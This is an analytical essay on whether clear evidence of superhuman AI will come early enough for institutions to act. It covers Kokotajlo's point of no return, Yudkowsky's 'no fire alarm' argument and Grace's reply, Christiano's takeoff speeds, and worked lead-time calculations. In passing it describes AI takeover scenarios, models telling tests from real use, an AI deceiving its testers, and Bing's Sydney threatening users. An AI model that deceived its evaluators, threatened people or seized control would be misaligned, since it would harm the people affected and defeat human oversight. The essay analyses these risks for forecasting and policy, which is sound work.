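# Whether clear evidence of superhuman AI will arrive before it is too late to act

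## What it would mean for the evidence to come in time

Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans, has existed for years in some domains, such as chess. But some researchers fear that a system that outperformed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work could permanently escape human control. Governments and AI companies can act now, based on arguments and forecasts, or wait for proof. Waiting would avoid unnecessary precautions if the danger turned out not to exist, but it works only if the proof comes early enough to use, and people who study AI disagree on whether it will.

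The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the stronger claim that waiting for clear evidence of a risk can make it impossible to mitigate.

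In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend preparing early. An intelligence explosion is a burst of progress that feeds on itself because AI does the AI research, and they think one is more likely than not this century. They argue that anyone who waits to be certain one is coming will have no time left to prepare, just as nobody can buy home insurance once the house is filling with smoke. This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but a weaker one against waiting for strong evidence, because strong evidence might come years before certainty does, and the insurance comparison gives no way to tell how many.

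The downside of acting early also depends on the action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which treats the matter as a problem for United States policy, compares two mistakes. If AI powerful enough to transform society arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous abilities go into use without safeguards and regulation becomes chaotic. If it arrives in 2050 and preparation began in the 2020s, the country has paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring that it can use anyway. On that comparison, acting early is clearly better. The case is less clear for regulation, because premature rules can favour rich incumbents over start-ups, obstruct open-source work, and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure because the research never happens. The case for waiting is therefore weak for measurement but much stronger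 for restrictions, so the timing of clear evidence matters most for restrictions.

### What the proof would be proof of

Narrow superhuman AI outperforms the best humans in one domain, while general superhuman AI does so across nearly all intellectual work. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a widely used scale by Morris and colleagues that makes the same distinction. On that scale, "superhuman" means better than 100% of humans, and the level below it, "virtuoso", means at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Its examples of narrow superhuman systems include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish. In 2024 it listed general superhuman AI as "not yet achieved".

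The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets an even higher standard for general superintelligence, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. A machine could outperform every individual scientist and still not meet that standard. The report also treats human-level general AI as a goal that companies have yet to reach.

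The distinction between narrow and general superhuman AI matters because a superhuman chess engine proves only that AI can surpass people at chess. Its relevance to other work is disputable, especially since AI ability is uneven. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to late 2025, describe leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Someone who doubts that general superhuman AI is near can reasonably keep that view after any number of narrow successes.

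Another unknown is the capability ceiling, the highest level of ability that AI can reach, in one domain or in general. The ceiling is low in noughts and crosses, where a careful child can play perfectly and no machine can do better. Nobody knows where it lies in scientific research or political persuasion. Theory describes an ideal endpoint, which Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI, but this does not establish what machines people can build. They also caution that even an AI far beyond human level might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate. Proof that AI has passed humans would therefore not establish how far past them it can go.

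Evidence of either kind is clear if it persuades most informed people, including people who doubted at first. This standard is demanding, since a test result that impresses only those who already expected it will rarely lead a legislature to act. But it doesn't require certainty, and some doubters may remain unconvinced.

### The test

Three more terms turn the question into one that has an answer. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer substantially reduce the risk from AI. Lead time is the time between clear evidence and the point of no return, and it is negative if the evidence comes afterwards. Response time is the time that institutions need to turn clear evidence into effective action. Write *E* for the date of clear evidence, *P* for the point of no return and *R* for the response time. The evidence comes in time only if

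*P* − *E* > *R*,

that is, only if lead time exceeds response time. Evidence that arrives two years before the point of no return sounds early, and is early for a company that can stop a training run within a day. For a treaty that takes three years to negotiate it is a year late. A positive lead time is thus necessary but not enough, and no lead time is long or short until somebody says which response it has to accommodate.

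In this test, *P* must be the date by which measures have to be *working*. If *P* were the last date on which people could usefully begin, it would already allow for the time they need, and subtracting *R* would count that time twice.

### Kokotajlo's point of no return

The idea of dating the danger by when people lose influence over it comes from a short 2020 post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. People planning careers in AI safety were asking when AI would take over, so they could avoid plans that would produce results too late. Kokotajlo argued that they should plan instead around the day when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. That day might come years before anyone deploys general superhuman AI, and years before economic growth accelerates sharply.

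In one of his three examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent but has not released it. Nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rival developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The conquest of the world might still take years, but the outcome is already settled.

Another example involves many weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy rather than a superhuman agent. Their abilities are improving much faster than the techniques for making them safe. The systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

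In the remaining example, AI is good only at persuasion. Either propaganda tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, or the people who worry about AI have themselves become worse at finding the truth.

These examples are illustrations, and Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to them. In the second and third, the point of no return passes before general superhuman AI exists, so a government that waited for clear evidence of such AI would get it too late. To act in time, it would need clear evidence of something earlier, such as rising dependence or failing public debate, and would have to recognize it as a sign of what was coming.

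Kokotajlo's first example also shows why the precaution about *P* is needed. In that example, the outcome is settled because too little time remains to persuade the rivals, so his date already accounts for part of the response time. Anyone who uses his date in the test should move it later by that amount.

Kokotajlo added that influence might decline over several years, and that the decline might already have begun. A commenter on his post thought this caveat should be the main point. On this view, a point of no return depends on the means of intervention, so it is not a fact about the world in the way a takeover would be. The commenter gave the example of a one-kilogram ball dropped from rest, which gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. If the only way to stop it is a net that can absorb up to 19.6 units, the point of no return comes after two seconds. With a net twice as strong, it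 comes after four. (The commenter wrote "force", but the arithmetic requires momentum.) The commenter added that real influence probably shrinks in many small steps, and that a pessimist should think most of it was lost long ago, some of it when OpenAI was founded.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He said he had always meant the date relative to a particular "we" with some influence today, and that he measured the loss against today's influence, however much there had been before. That answers the complaint about the past, but it doesn't establish a single date. Setting one requires choosing a group of people, a set of measures they could take, and the fraction of their present influence below which the cause counts as lost. Different choices give different dates, and influence can rise as well as fall, for instance when researchers find a better safety technique.

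If the point of no return can be placed only to within a year, the test still works when lead time exceeds response time by five years, but it is too rough to settle the question when the margin is three months. The falling ball example also shows that preparation can help in two ways. An institution that has its measures ready needs less time to respond, and if those measures are also stronger, they will still work at a later date.

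### Signs, agreement and action

People who argue about whether there will be warning often mean different things by "warning". Some mean that signs of danger will exist, such as test results or a warning shot (a harmful or nearly harmful AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could reveal a larger danger). Others mean that people will agree on what the signs mean, or that somebody will act on them. Someone can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others.

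An invented timeline can show the effect of each delay separately. Suppose that companies hand more and more of their research to AI systems, and that the point of no return is 1 January 2034, after which the economy depends on these systems too heavily for anyone to withdraw them. All other dates are also 1 January. In the first row all goes well, and in each later row one delay is longer.

| What happens | Signs appear | Most doubters agree | Safeguards work | Lead time | Response time | In time? |
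|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goes well | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2 years | 1 year | Yes |
| Signs come late | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | −1 year | 1 year | No |
| Agreement comes late | 2031 | 2035 | 2036 | −1 year | 1 year | No |
| Action comes late | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 | 2 years | 3 years | No |

Late signs and late agreement both give a lead time of minus one year, but they need very different remedies. Late signs call for better tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Better tests would not help the people in the next row, who had the results in 2031 and spent four years disputing them. The people in the last row agreed two years before the deadline, then took three years to act.

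The kind of disagreement in the third row need not come from ignorance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, traces part of the dispute to different standards of evidence and different views on whether precaution is premature or overdue. Two of the speakers reject assigning a probability to AI doom because they think the scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms or credit machines with intentions they cannot have. A higher test score gives people with this view no reason to change their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm for AI is largely about this step, and so are two of Kokotajlo's three examples, the unreleased agent and the persuasion tools. His other example, AI in the economy, involves a failure to act, and none of the three depends on a shortage of signs.

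### Smooth progress can be fast

Many people who expect ample warning argue that AI progress will be continuous, meaning without large jumps above the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a jump that achieves at once what would have taken many years on the earlier trend. Neither term describes speed, though people often use "continuous" to mean "slow". This confusion matters most in arguments about takeoff, the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence, because a takeoff can be continuous and still finish within a year.

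Genewein and colleagues calculate the growth of "effective compute" by multiplying three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten billionfold in ten. On a logarithmic chart, this growth is a straight line with no jumps.

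Effective compute is an input, and ability may grow much more slowly. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute of the step before, tenfold growth in compute each year yields only one step a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think no definitive answer is possible at present.

Growth can also be smooth and faster than exponential. If AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate itself may rise as AI improves. In the simplest case, which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the current level:

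*dx/dt* = *kx*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *kx*₀*t*).

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes six, then three, and the formula reaches infinity at month 24. The curve has no break before then. No physical process follows such a curve to the end, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend it into an S-shape, but they say nobody knows where those frictions would set in when AI automates AI research. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

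If AI progress is continuous, weaker systems will come before stronger ones, so there will be something to observe along the way. But the time between a system that convinces doubters and one that can't be controlled depends on how fast capabilities grow and how far apart the two systems are in capability. Even a sudden jump could give warning if it stopped well short of the dangerous level and progress was slow afterward. It could persuade doubters quickly and still leave years to act.

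## The argument that there will be no fire alarm

An AI system that is not yet dangerous might persuade doubters, or it might only give them something new to argue about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued in a 2017 essay that the disagreement would last until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work. He was responding to people who said AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He thought they were waiting for some future event to show that it was time to start, and that no such event would happen before AGI itself.

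Yudkowsky called the missing event a fire alarm. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. Yet people who sit and look at smoke will get up when the alarm rings. He argues that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. His argument about AI can be set out in five steps.

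1. An alarm moves people by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to act, and it can do so even when it is weak evidence of danger.
2. Experts feel that a technology is distant until they can see how to build it.
3. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows, while most experts judge by what they know themselves.
4. Whenever AI succeeds at an impressive task, people can reply that the task was easier than anyone had thought.
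5. Every sign short of AGI therefore stays open to dispute, and none will create common knowledge that it is time to act.

Yudkowsky grants that there may be warning signs. He even imagines a flood of results so striking that some sober researchers suggest AGI might be only 15 years away. But he argues that people will always be able to dispute what such signs mean: "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". He also gave a substantial probability to a simpler scenario, in which outsiders see very little until AGI exists.

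### Why experts might not see it coming

Yudkowsky argues that experts misjudge how far off a technology is, and Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi are among his examples. Each thought his own breakthrough was remote or impossible a few years before he achieved it. Someone who can't see how to build a thing tends to say it is fifty years away, whether it is actually fifty years away or two. Such an estimate reflects the forecaster's own puzzlement, so it is little help in predicting the date.

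Researchers also judge how far off advanced AI is by how laborious their own work is. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years ago the whole field could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five years, which sounded right to him. Researchers at the frontier don't feel this improvement because their employers pay them to work on whatever is still hard, and that work is as frustrating as ever in the year before a breakthrough.

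He also described a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. A recent result on the schemas had been in the 50 to 60% range, and within months a paper reported about 70%. He acknowledged that the Winograd forecast still stood when he wrote, but he took the silence to mean that the panel had no model of future progress.

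The panel may have had no such model in mind, but their silence doesn't prove it, because a forecaster can be confident about a whole without being confident about any part. Suppose AGI requires solutions to twenty separate problems, each with an independent 80% chance of being solved within ten years. The chance that all twenty are solved in that time is about 1%, yet nobody could name one that would probably remain unsolved.

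The claim about the best-informed group is harder to fault. A person with average knowledge of a field doesn't know what the leading project has worked out, and rarely allows for that gap. But if the leading group sees AGI coming, the sign exists and is only private. A disclosure rule or an employee who speaks out could make it public, although outsiders would still have to decide whether to believe it.

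A reader of the essay offered a comparison that doesn't depend on secrecy or bias. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up expects to need 20 rolls. After a hundred failures they still expect to need 20 more, and this is true even just before the roll that succeeds. If the last insights needed for AGI arrive like that, even a perfect forecaster will give no warning. The comparison fails to the extent that partial successes in AI research show how much work remains, since a failed roll gives no such information. The comparison also weakens the case for waiting, because the chance of success is 5% on every roll, so anyone who would take precautions before the hundredth roll has the same reason to take them before the first.

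### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the easy task

People who work in AI sometimes complain that critics stop calling a feat intelligent once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky thinks the critics often have a point, because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines master will therefore tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

He gives the example of chess, where some people once thought that a computer could become world champion only after progress towards AGI. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using methods that were hard to apply to anything else. The match gave some information about progress in AI, but it mostly showed that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence.

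AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that mastered the board game Go, looked different to him. He read the paper on its design, concluded that it applied fairly general techniques to one game, and revised his view of how far existing methods could go. But he had no way to show that the victory meant AGI was ten years away, and anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easy. Even people who had named Go in advance as a warning sign disagreed about how much to worry. One reader wrote that Go had been on their own list of things to expect shortly before the end, and that AlphaGo's success had made them far more worried, though still much less worried than many people they had talked to.

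Reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same result. In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben both start with a 20% belief that AI has recently become much more general, and both think that if it has, a program will win at Go with 90% probability. They disagree only about how likely the program is to win through a narrow trick if it hasn't, which Ana puts at 10% and Ben at 60%. When the program wins, Bayes' rule raises Ana's belief to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, and Ben's to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. Neither has made a mistake, and the match itself can't settle whose estimate of narrow tricks was better.

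### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky based his claim about how alarms work on an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). Students filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters piped white smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to show no concern, and others sat in groups of three real participants.

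| People in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% of the students reported it |
| Three students | Somebody reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If students in groups of three had acted as independently as the students who sat alone, someone would have reported the smoke in more than 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the 24 students in those groups reported it, one of them in the first four minutes, though the smoke grew thick enough to make people cough.

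The students who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking silly. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a gas to make them answer the questionnaire truthfully. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others. Latane and Darley therefore preferred the explanation that other people's calm changes how a person interprets the smoke. Yudkowsky instead says that people suspect a fire and fear embarrassment. An alarm that makes it respectable to act would help people who are privately worried, but would do much less for those who sincerely believe there is no fire.

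A companion experiment suggests that embarrassment may be only part of the explanation. Darley and Latane had participants listen to someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Participants couldn't see or talk to any other listener, so no onlooker could judge them. Everyone who believed they were the only listener tried to help, compared with 62% of those who believed that four others could hear. Darley and Latane proposed that each of these listeners could assume somebody else must be doing something.

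Later research supports the general pattern. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), describes many studies in which the presence of others made people less likely to help. There is less evidence for the smoke experiment itself. Grace (2021), in the most thorough criticism of Yudkowsky's essay, describes a filmed rerun that the psychologist in charge never wrote up.

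The presence of others seems to deter people from helping much less when the danger is clear. In *The unresponsive bystander* (2006), Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues predicted that the bystander effect would vanish in dangerous emergencies, partly because people recognise them faster. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, participants in their experiment saw a man appear to become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help. Groups may therefore need no alarm when the threat is plain, but they may still need one for AGI if Yudkowsky is right that its signs will be ambiguous, like smoke.

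None of these percentages applies to a government. The students were strangers with a few minutes to decide, no leader, and no duty to look for fires. Governments have years, employ people to look for hazards, and face journalists and opponents who gain by raising the alarm. Grace adds that plenty of people advertise their fears. People care mostly about criticism from their own community, so once a fear belongs to one political side, members of that side risk more embarrassment by seeming calm than by seeming afraid. She also points out that the smoke was harmless, so the groups who stayed put were right about the danger. The experiments do show that people who would act when alone can fail to act in a group without being stupid or indifferent. That seems most relevant to small circles of experts who know each other and have reputations to protect, such as the conference panel.

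### Whether fires have fire alarms

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, is agnostic about whether AI will have a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. Her objection is that hardly anything has one, including fires. In the filmed rerun, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a smoke detector was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and moved quickly once someone in an official-looking vest gave them. All ten people killed in the 1979 fire at the Manchester Woolworths were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace is unsure how much of that was due to social pressure. She also collected a month of tweets about ignored alarms, but these are weaker evidence because some may have been about drills.

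These failures pose a logical problem for the common-knowledge account. Common knowledge that leaving is acceptable requires everyone to be sure that everyone else knows it too. If people sometimes sit through alarms, a person who hears one can't be sure that the others regard it as a reason to leave, so the alarm doesn't create that common knowledge.

Her own account is more mundane. She guesses that alarms mostly wake people who are asleep or alert those in another part of the building. They also give a cautious person a reason to get up and look around besides thinking they smell smoke. In a school or dormitory, people also leave because someone in authority will be angry if they stay. The official who wrote that rule did so calmly, long before any fire, and didn't risk looking frightened. Each of these mechanisms can work on just a few people, and none requires everyone to change their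 mind at once.

Without an alarm, Grace says, people usually compare impressions. One asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried. She and a group of colleagues once heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. They joked about it and moved on, but she kept checking her phone. People can lose a concern this way as easily as gain one, but their level of concern does respond to evidence, and she thinks public concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew in much this way. She therefore advises against rushing into AI safety work merely because no alarm will ring. She recommends that people instead judge the evidence as it comes and correct for a probable bias towards calm.

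She is unsure what that bias is. Leaving a room may feel like a bid for others to follow, and the painful part may be that nobody does. To distinguish this from a fear of seeming afraid, she suggests imagining that you announce, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person". Saying this should make leaving harder if people dread seeming fearful, but easier if they dread a failed bid for leadership. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier, though the experiment has not been run.

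Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decided how much smoke should set off the siren and taught everyone else that it means "go outside". No natural event would produce that shared response, and no AI result will produce it by itself. She therefore recommends choosing measurable benchmarks ahead of time, getting authorities to agree on what reaching them would mean and which precautions would follow, and publishing how far away they are. One such alarm is a danger threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a developer or institute names in advance as a trigger for safeguards.

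### When nobody has built the alarm

One reader of Grace's reply accepted that natural alarms are rare and thought this made matters worse, because ways of creating common knowledge take effort and will be missing wherever nobody has set them up. The reader saw little evidence that people coordinate effectively before a disaster without them, and cited COVID-19, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and continuing climate change. These are all failures, while Grace's examples lean towards cases where concern worked, and neither set gives a success rate. The failures do counter any suggestion that the ordinary process is good enough, though Grace hardly claims that it is. She says in a footnote that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late.

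People are also better prepared for a fire alarm than they would be for an AI alarm. Almost everyone has seen a fire, and schools drill children to leave when the bell rings. An AI alarm would have to work on people who have never practised a response and have no experience of the danger.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about institutions that plan to do better later. In MIRI's early years, people who had donated the year before tended to donate again, while people who had planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to. He expects a government or research field that mishandles today's evidence to mishandle tomorrow's too. The same problem applies to deliberately created alarms, since these institutions would have to agree on them. But agreement may be easier in advance, because someone confident that AI will never reach a certain threshold gives up little by promising to act if it does.

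The promise to worry after a warning shot can still fail, because people have to decide whether an event was one. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this point after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened some of its users in 2023. Some observers saw the threats as a warning shot, but by Gwern's account the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin saw them as a bug to patch. Gwern concluded that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The promise therefore doesn't commit anyone to treating a particular event as a warning shot.

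Gwern also explained why near misses tend to reassure people. People call an incident a disaster, not a warning, if it does serious harm, and if it doesn't, they can infer that the danger is small. A weak system's early attempt at deception will also look clumsy, even endearing, like a small child's threat to kill someone. After enough such incidents, people stop noticing them. Gwern compared this to industrial accidents, after which investigators find a string of ignored warnings.

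All evidence needs interpretation, including incidents, but some conclusions have much better support than others. The circularity also disappears if people specify the event beforehand in terms that an outsider can check. Investigators of industrial accidents study the plants that blew up. Similar faults may have occurred at many plants that never blew up, and without counting those, nobody can say how good a warning each fault was. An observer who dismisses one near miss may therefore be complacent or may have judged the odds correctly.

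### Which premises survive

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that alarms work by creating common knowledge. Common knowledge can help people act, but real alarms often fail to create it and can work in other ways. Common knowledge is also a stricter requirement than clear evidence, since most informed people could be privately convinced while believing that their colleagues are not. A poll or a joint statement can correct that mistake fairly quickly, so the lack of a natural alarm need not delay action for decades.

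The claims about experts hold up better. They give us reason to distrust confident statements that AGI is far away, but no reason to think it is near.

The claim that any single success is open to dispute has held up almost entirely, and one of Yudkowsky's own signs illustrates it. He wrote that some leading scientists would believe in AGI only when a system seemed smart in conversation. He equated that with AGI having already arrived, which would make waiting for the sign useless. After chatbots became good at conversation, one reader returned to his essay to ask whether ChatGPT's seeming smart meant that it was AGI or that the reader's perception was wrong. Yudkowsky was right that the sign would be arguable, but it came earlier than he expected, early enough for people to argue about it.

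His conclusion requires more than this, because a series of signs can be convincing when no single one is. Suppose AI masters other tasks as informative as Go, and that narrow tricks would have to succeed at each one independently. Every success then multiplies Ana's odds by 9 and Ben's by 1.5. Ana reaches 95% after two successes, and Ben reaches 94% after ten. Ben can hold out longer by supposing that one trick works on many tasks, but a trick that works on enough unrelated tasks begins to look like general intelligence. So doubt can delay agreement without preventing it, in this example by eight successes. Those would take eight years if AI mastered one such task a year, and eight months if it mastered one a month.

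## How much warning continuous progress would give

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, expects doubters to see plenty of evidence from weaker AI systems before dangerous ones arrive. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the best-known argument for a gradual transition.

Paul Christiano argues that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one. The worse version would still be enormously valuable, and its owners would put it to work, so a much more powerful system would arrive in an economy that weaker systems had already transformed. He similarly answers people who think AI will take off by improving itself that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come first, and research will already have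 sped up.

Christiano expects a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles, a prediction that people can check. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in an ordinary year, so it would be hard to miss. He thought AI that was merely "very powerful" might raise output by 50% in a year, and that it would arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could double output in a year.

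Christiano called this a slow takeoff, which is confusing because it would be moderate by the definitions that AI Impacts quotes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In those definitions, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

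The argument that continuous progress would give warning works best for abilities that companies are trying to sell. Companies will sell slightly worse coding assistants before better ones, and the sales will show up in their accounts. An ability to deceive testers could improve just as smoothly, but because nobody sells it, no sales figures would show the improvement.

### Why output may not show it

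In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. Yudkowsky replied, in a long written debate with him in 2021, that world output might barely change before the end. Regulators, licences and habit keep new technology out of much of the economy for years, so an AI that could do the work might never be used for it. But an AI able to seize control wouldn't need approval to do so. The researcher Tom Davidson has described the extreme version, in which regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power.

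Even without regulatory barriers, smooth growth in AI output can be hard to see in total output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year before |
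|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but a person watching only world output sees little change until year 3. World output first doubles within a single year between years 5 and 6. Over the four years before that, it grows by 98%, just short of the doubling Christiano predicted. His prediction would hold if human output also grew by an ordinary 3% a year. Either way, the growth in years 3 and 4 would be hard to ignore. This arithmetic therefore supports Yudkowsky only if it is already almost too late to act when AI produces a tenth as much as all human workers.

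Output would rise earlier if AI made human workers more productive as well as replacing them. One commenter on the post thought this effect would be small because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI instantly does half of a job and a person still does the other half at the old speed, the whole job goes only twice as fast.

Kokotajlo rejects output as the measure. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argued that the point of no return could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and would probably come before. Christiano's prediction could therefore come true in full without giving any warning. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google instead, because investors might anticipate the profits before they appeared in output. Share prices would move earlier, but they would rise whether the AI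 was safe or dangerous.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly exist soon, and that there would probably be no strong consensus about this until such systems posed a meaningful existential risk every year. He added that there need not be any fire alarm. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much change will be visible, but much less about whether people will agree on what it means.

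### A worked example

The lead time that a given pace would allow can be calculated once somebody assumes where the evidence and the danger lie. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Assume that evidence becomes clear when the horizon reaches 40 hours, about a working week, and that the point of no return comes at 2,000 hours, about a working year. Both thresholds are invented, and nobody has shown that either event happens at any particular horizon. The number of doublings between them is

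log₂(2,000 / 40) = 5.64,

and with steady growth the lead time is 5.64 times the doubling time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and other groups have reported doubling times across roughly the range used here.

| How the horizon grows after the evidence is clear | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 39.5 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | 22.6 months |
| Doubles every 3 months | 16.9 months |
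| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less than the last | 17.9 months |
| Doubles every 4 months, with one eightfold jump | 10.6 months |

Progress is continuous in every row except the last. Even among the continuous cases, the longest warning is more than twice the shortest. A response that takes two years to organize would succeed only in the first row.

An eightfold jump skips three doublings, which removes 12 months of warning if the doubling time is four months and 21 months if it is seven. The seven-month trend would still leave 18.5 months, more than a three-month trend gives without a jump. The pace of progress therefore matters at least as much as jumps in estimating how much warning to expect.

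The amount of warning also depends on where a jump in the horizon occurs. A jump from 5 hours to 40 would bring both the evidence and the point of no return sooner, but leave the time between them unchanged. A jump from 39 hours to more than 2,000 would make both arrive at the same time.

Acceleration removes more of the warning time when the thresholds are farther apart. If the point of no return were at 40,000 hours, almost ten doublings would separate it from the evidence. At a steady four months per doubling, that would give about 40 months of warning. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would give only about 26. With doublings that kept shortening at that rate, the warning would never exceed 40 months, however far apart the thresholds were.

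Time spent disagreeing would come out of the same lead time. If doubters held out until the horizon reached 160 hours, two doublings would pass, and the lead time at the four-month pace would fall from 22.6 months to 14.6. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, the delay would be 14 months, but the lead time would also be longer to begin with.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The 10% in the table is a guess, but the doublings could shorten because AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, which produce more capable AI, which helps researchers even more.

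In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the later system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. He simulated how quickly rising investment and AI's own contribution to research would provide that increase, and his central estimate was about three years. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues calculate, the same increase would take four years.

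The time saved isn't spread evenly over those years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that early coding tools speed research up only a little, while systems close to human level could do most of the work. The early stages should therefore take slightly less time than in a simple projection, and the later ones much less. Most of the shortening happens after AI has become impressive, so anyone who waits for evidence and then assumes that the pace at that point will last will overestimate the time left.

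The shortening may also happen where few people can see it. In Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Davidson and two co-authors describe three feedback loops, in which AI can improve software, design better chips, or help manufacture more of them. New factories take years to build and are hard to hide, but software can improve inside existing data centres. The software loop would therefore have the shortest delays and leave the fewest public traces.

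Whether such a loop feeds on itself or dies out depends on its strength, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how to measure that. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up without any more human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

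(algorithmic efficiency gained from more research effort) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from more efficient algorithms) > 1.

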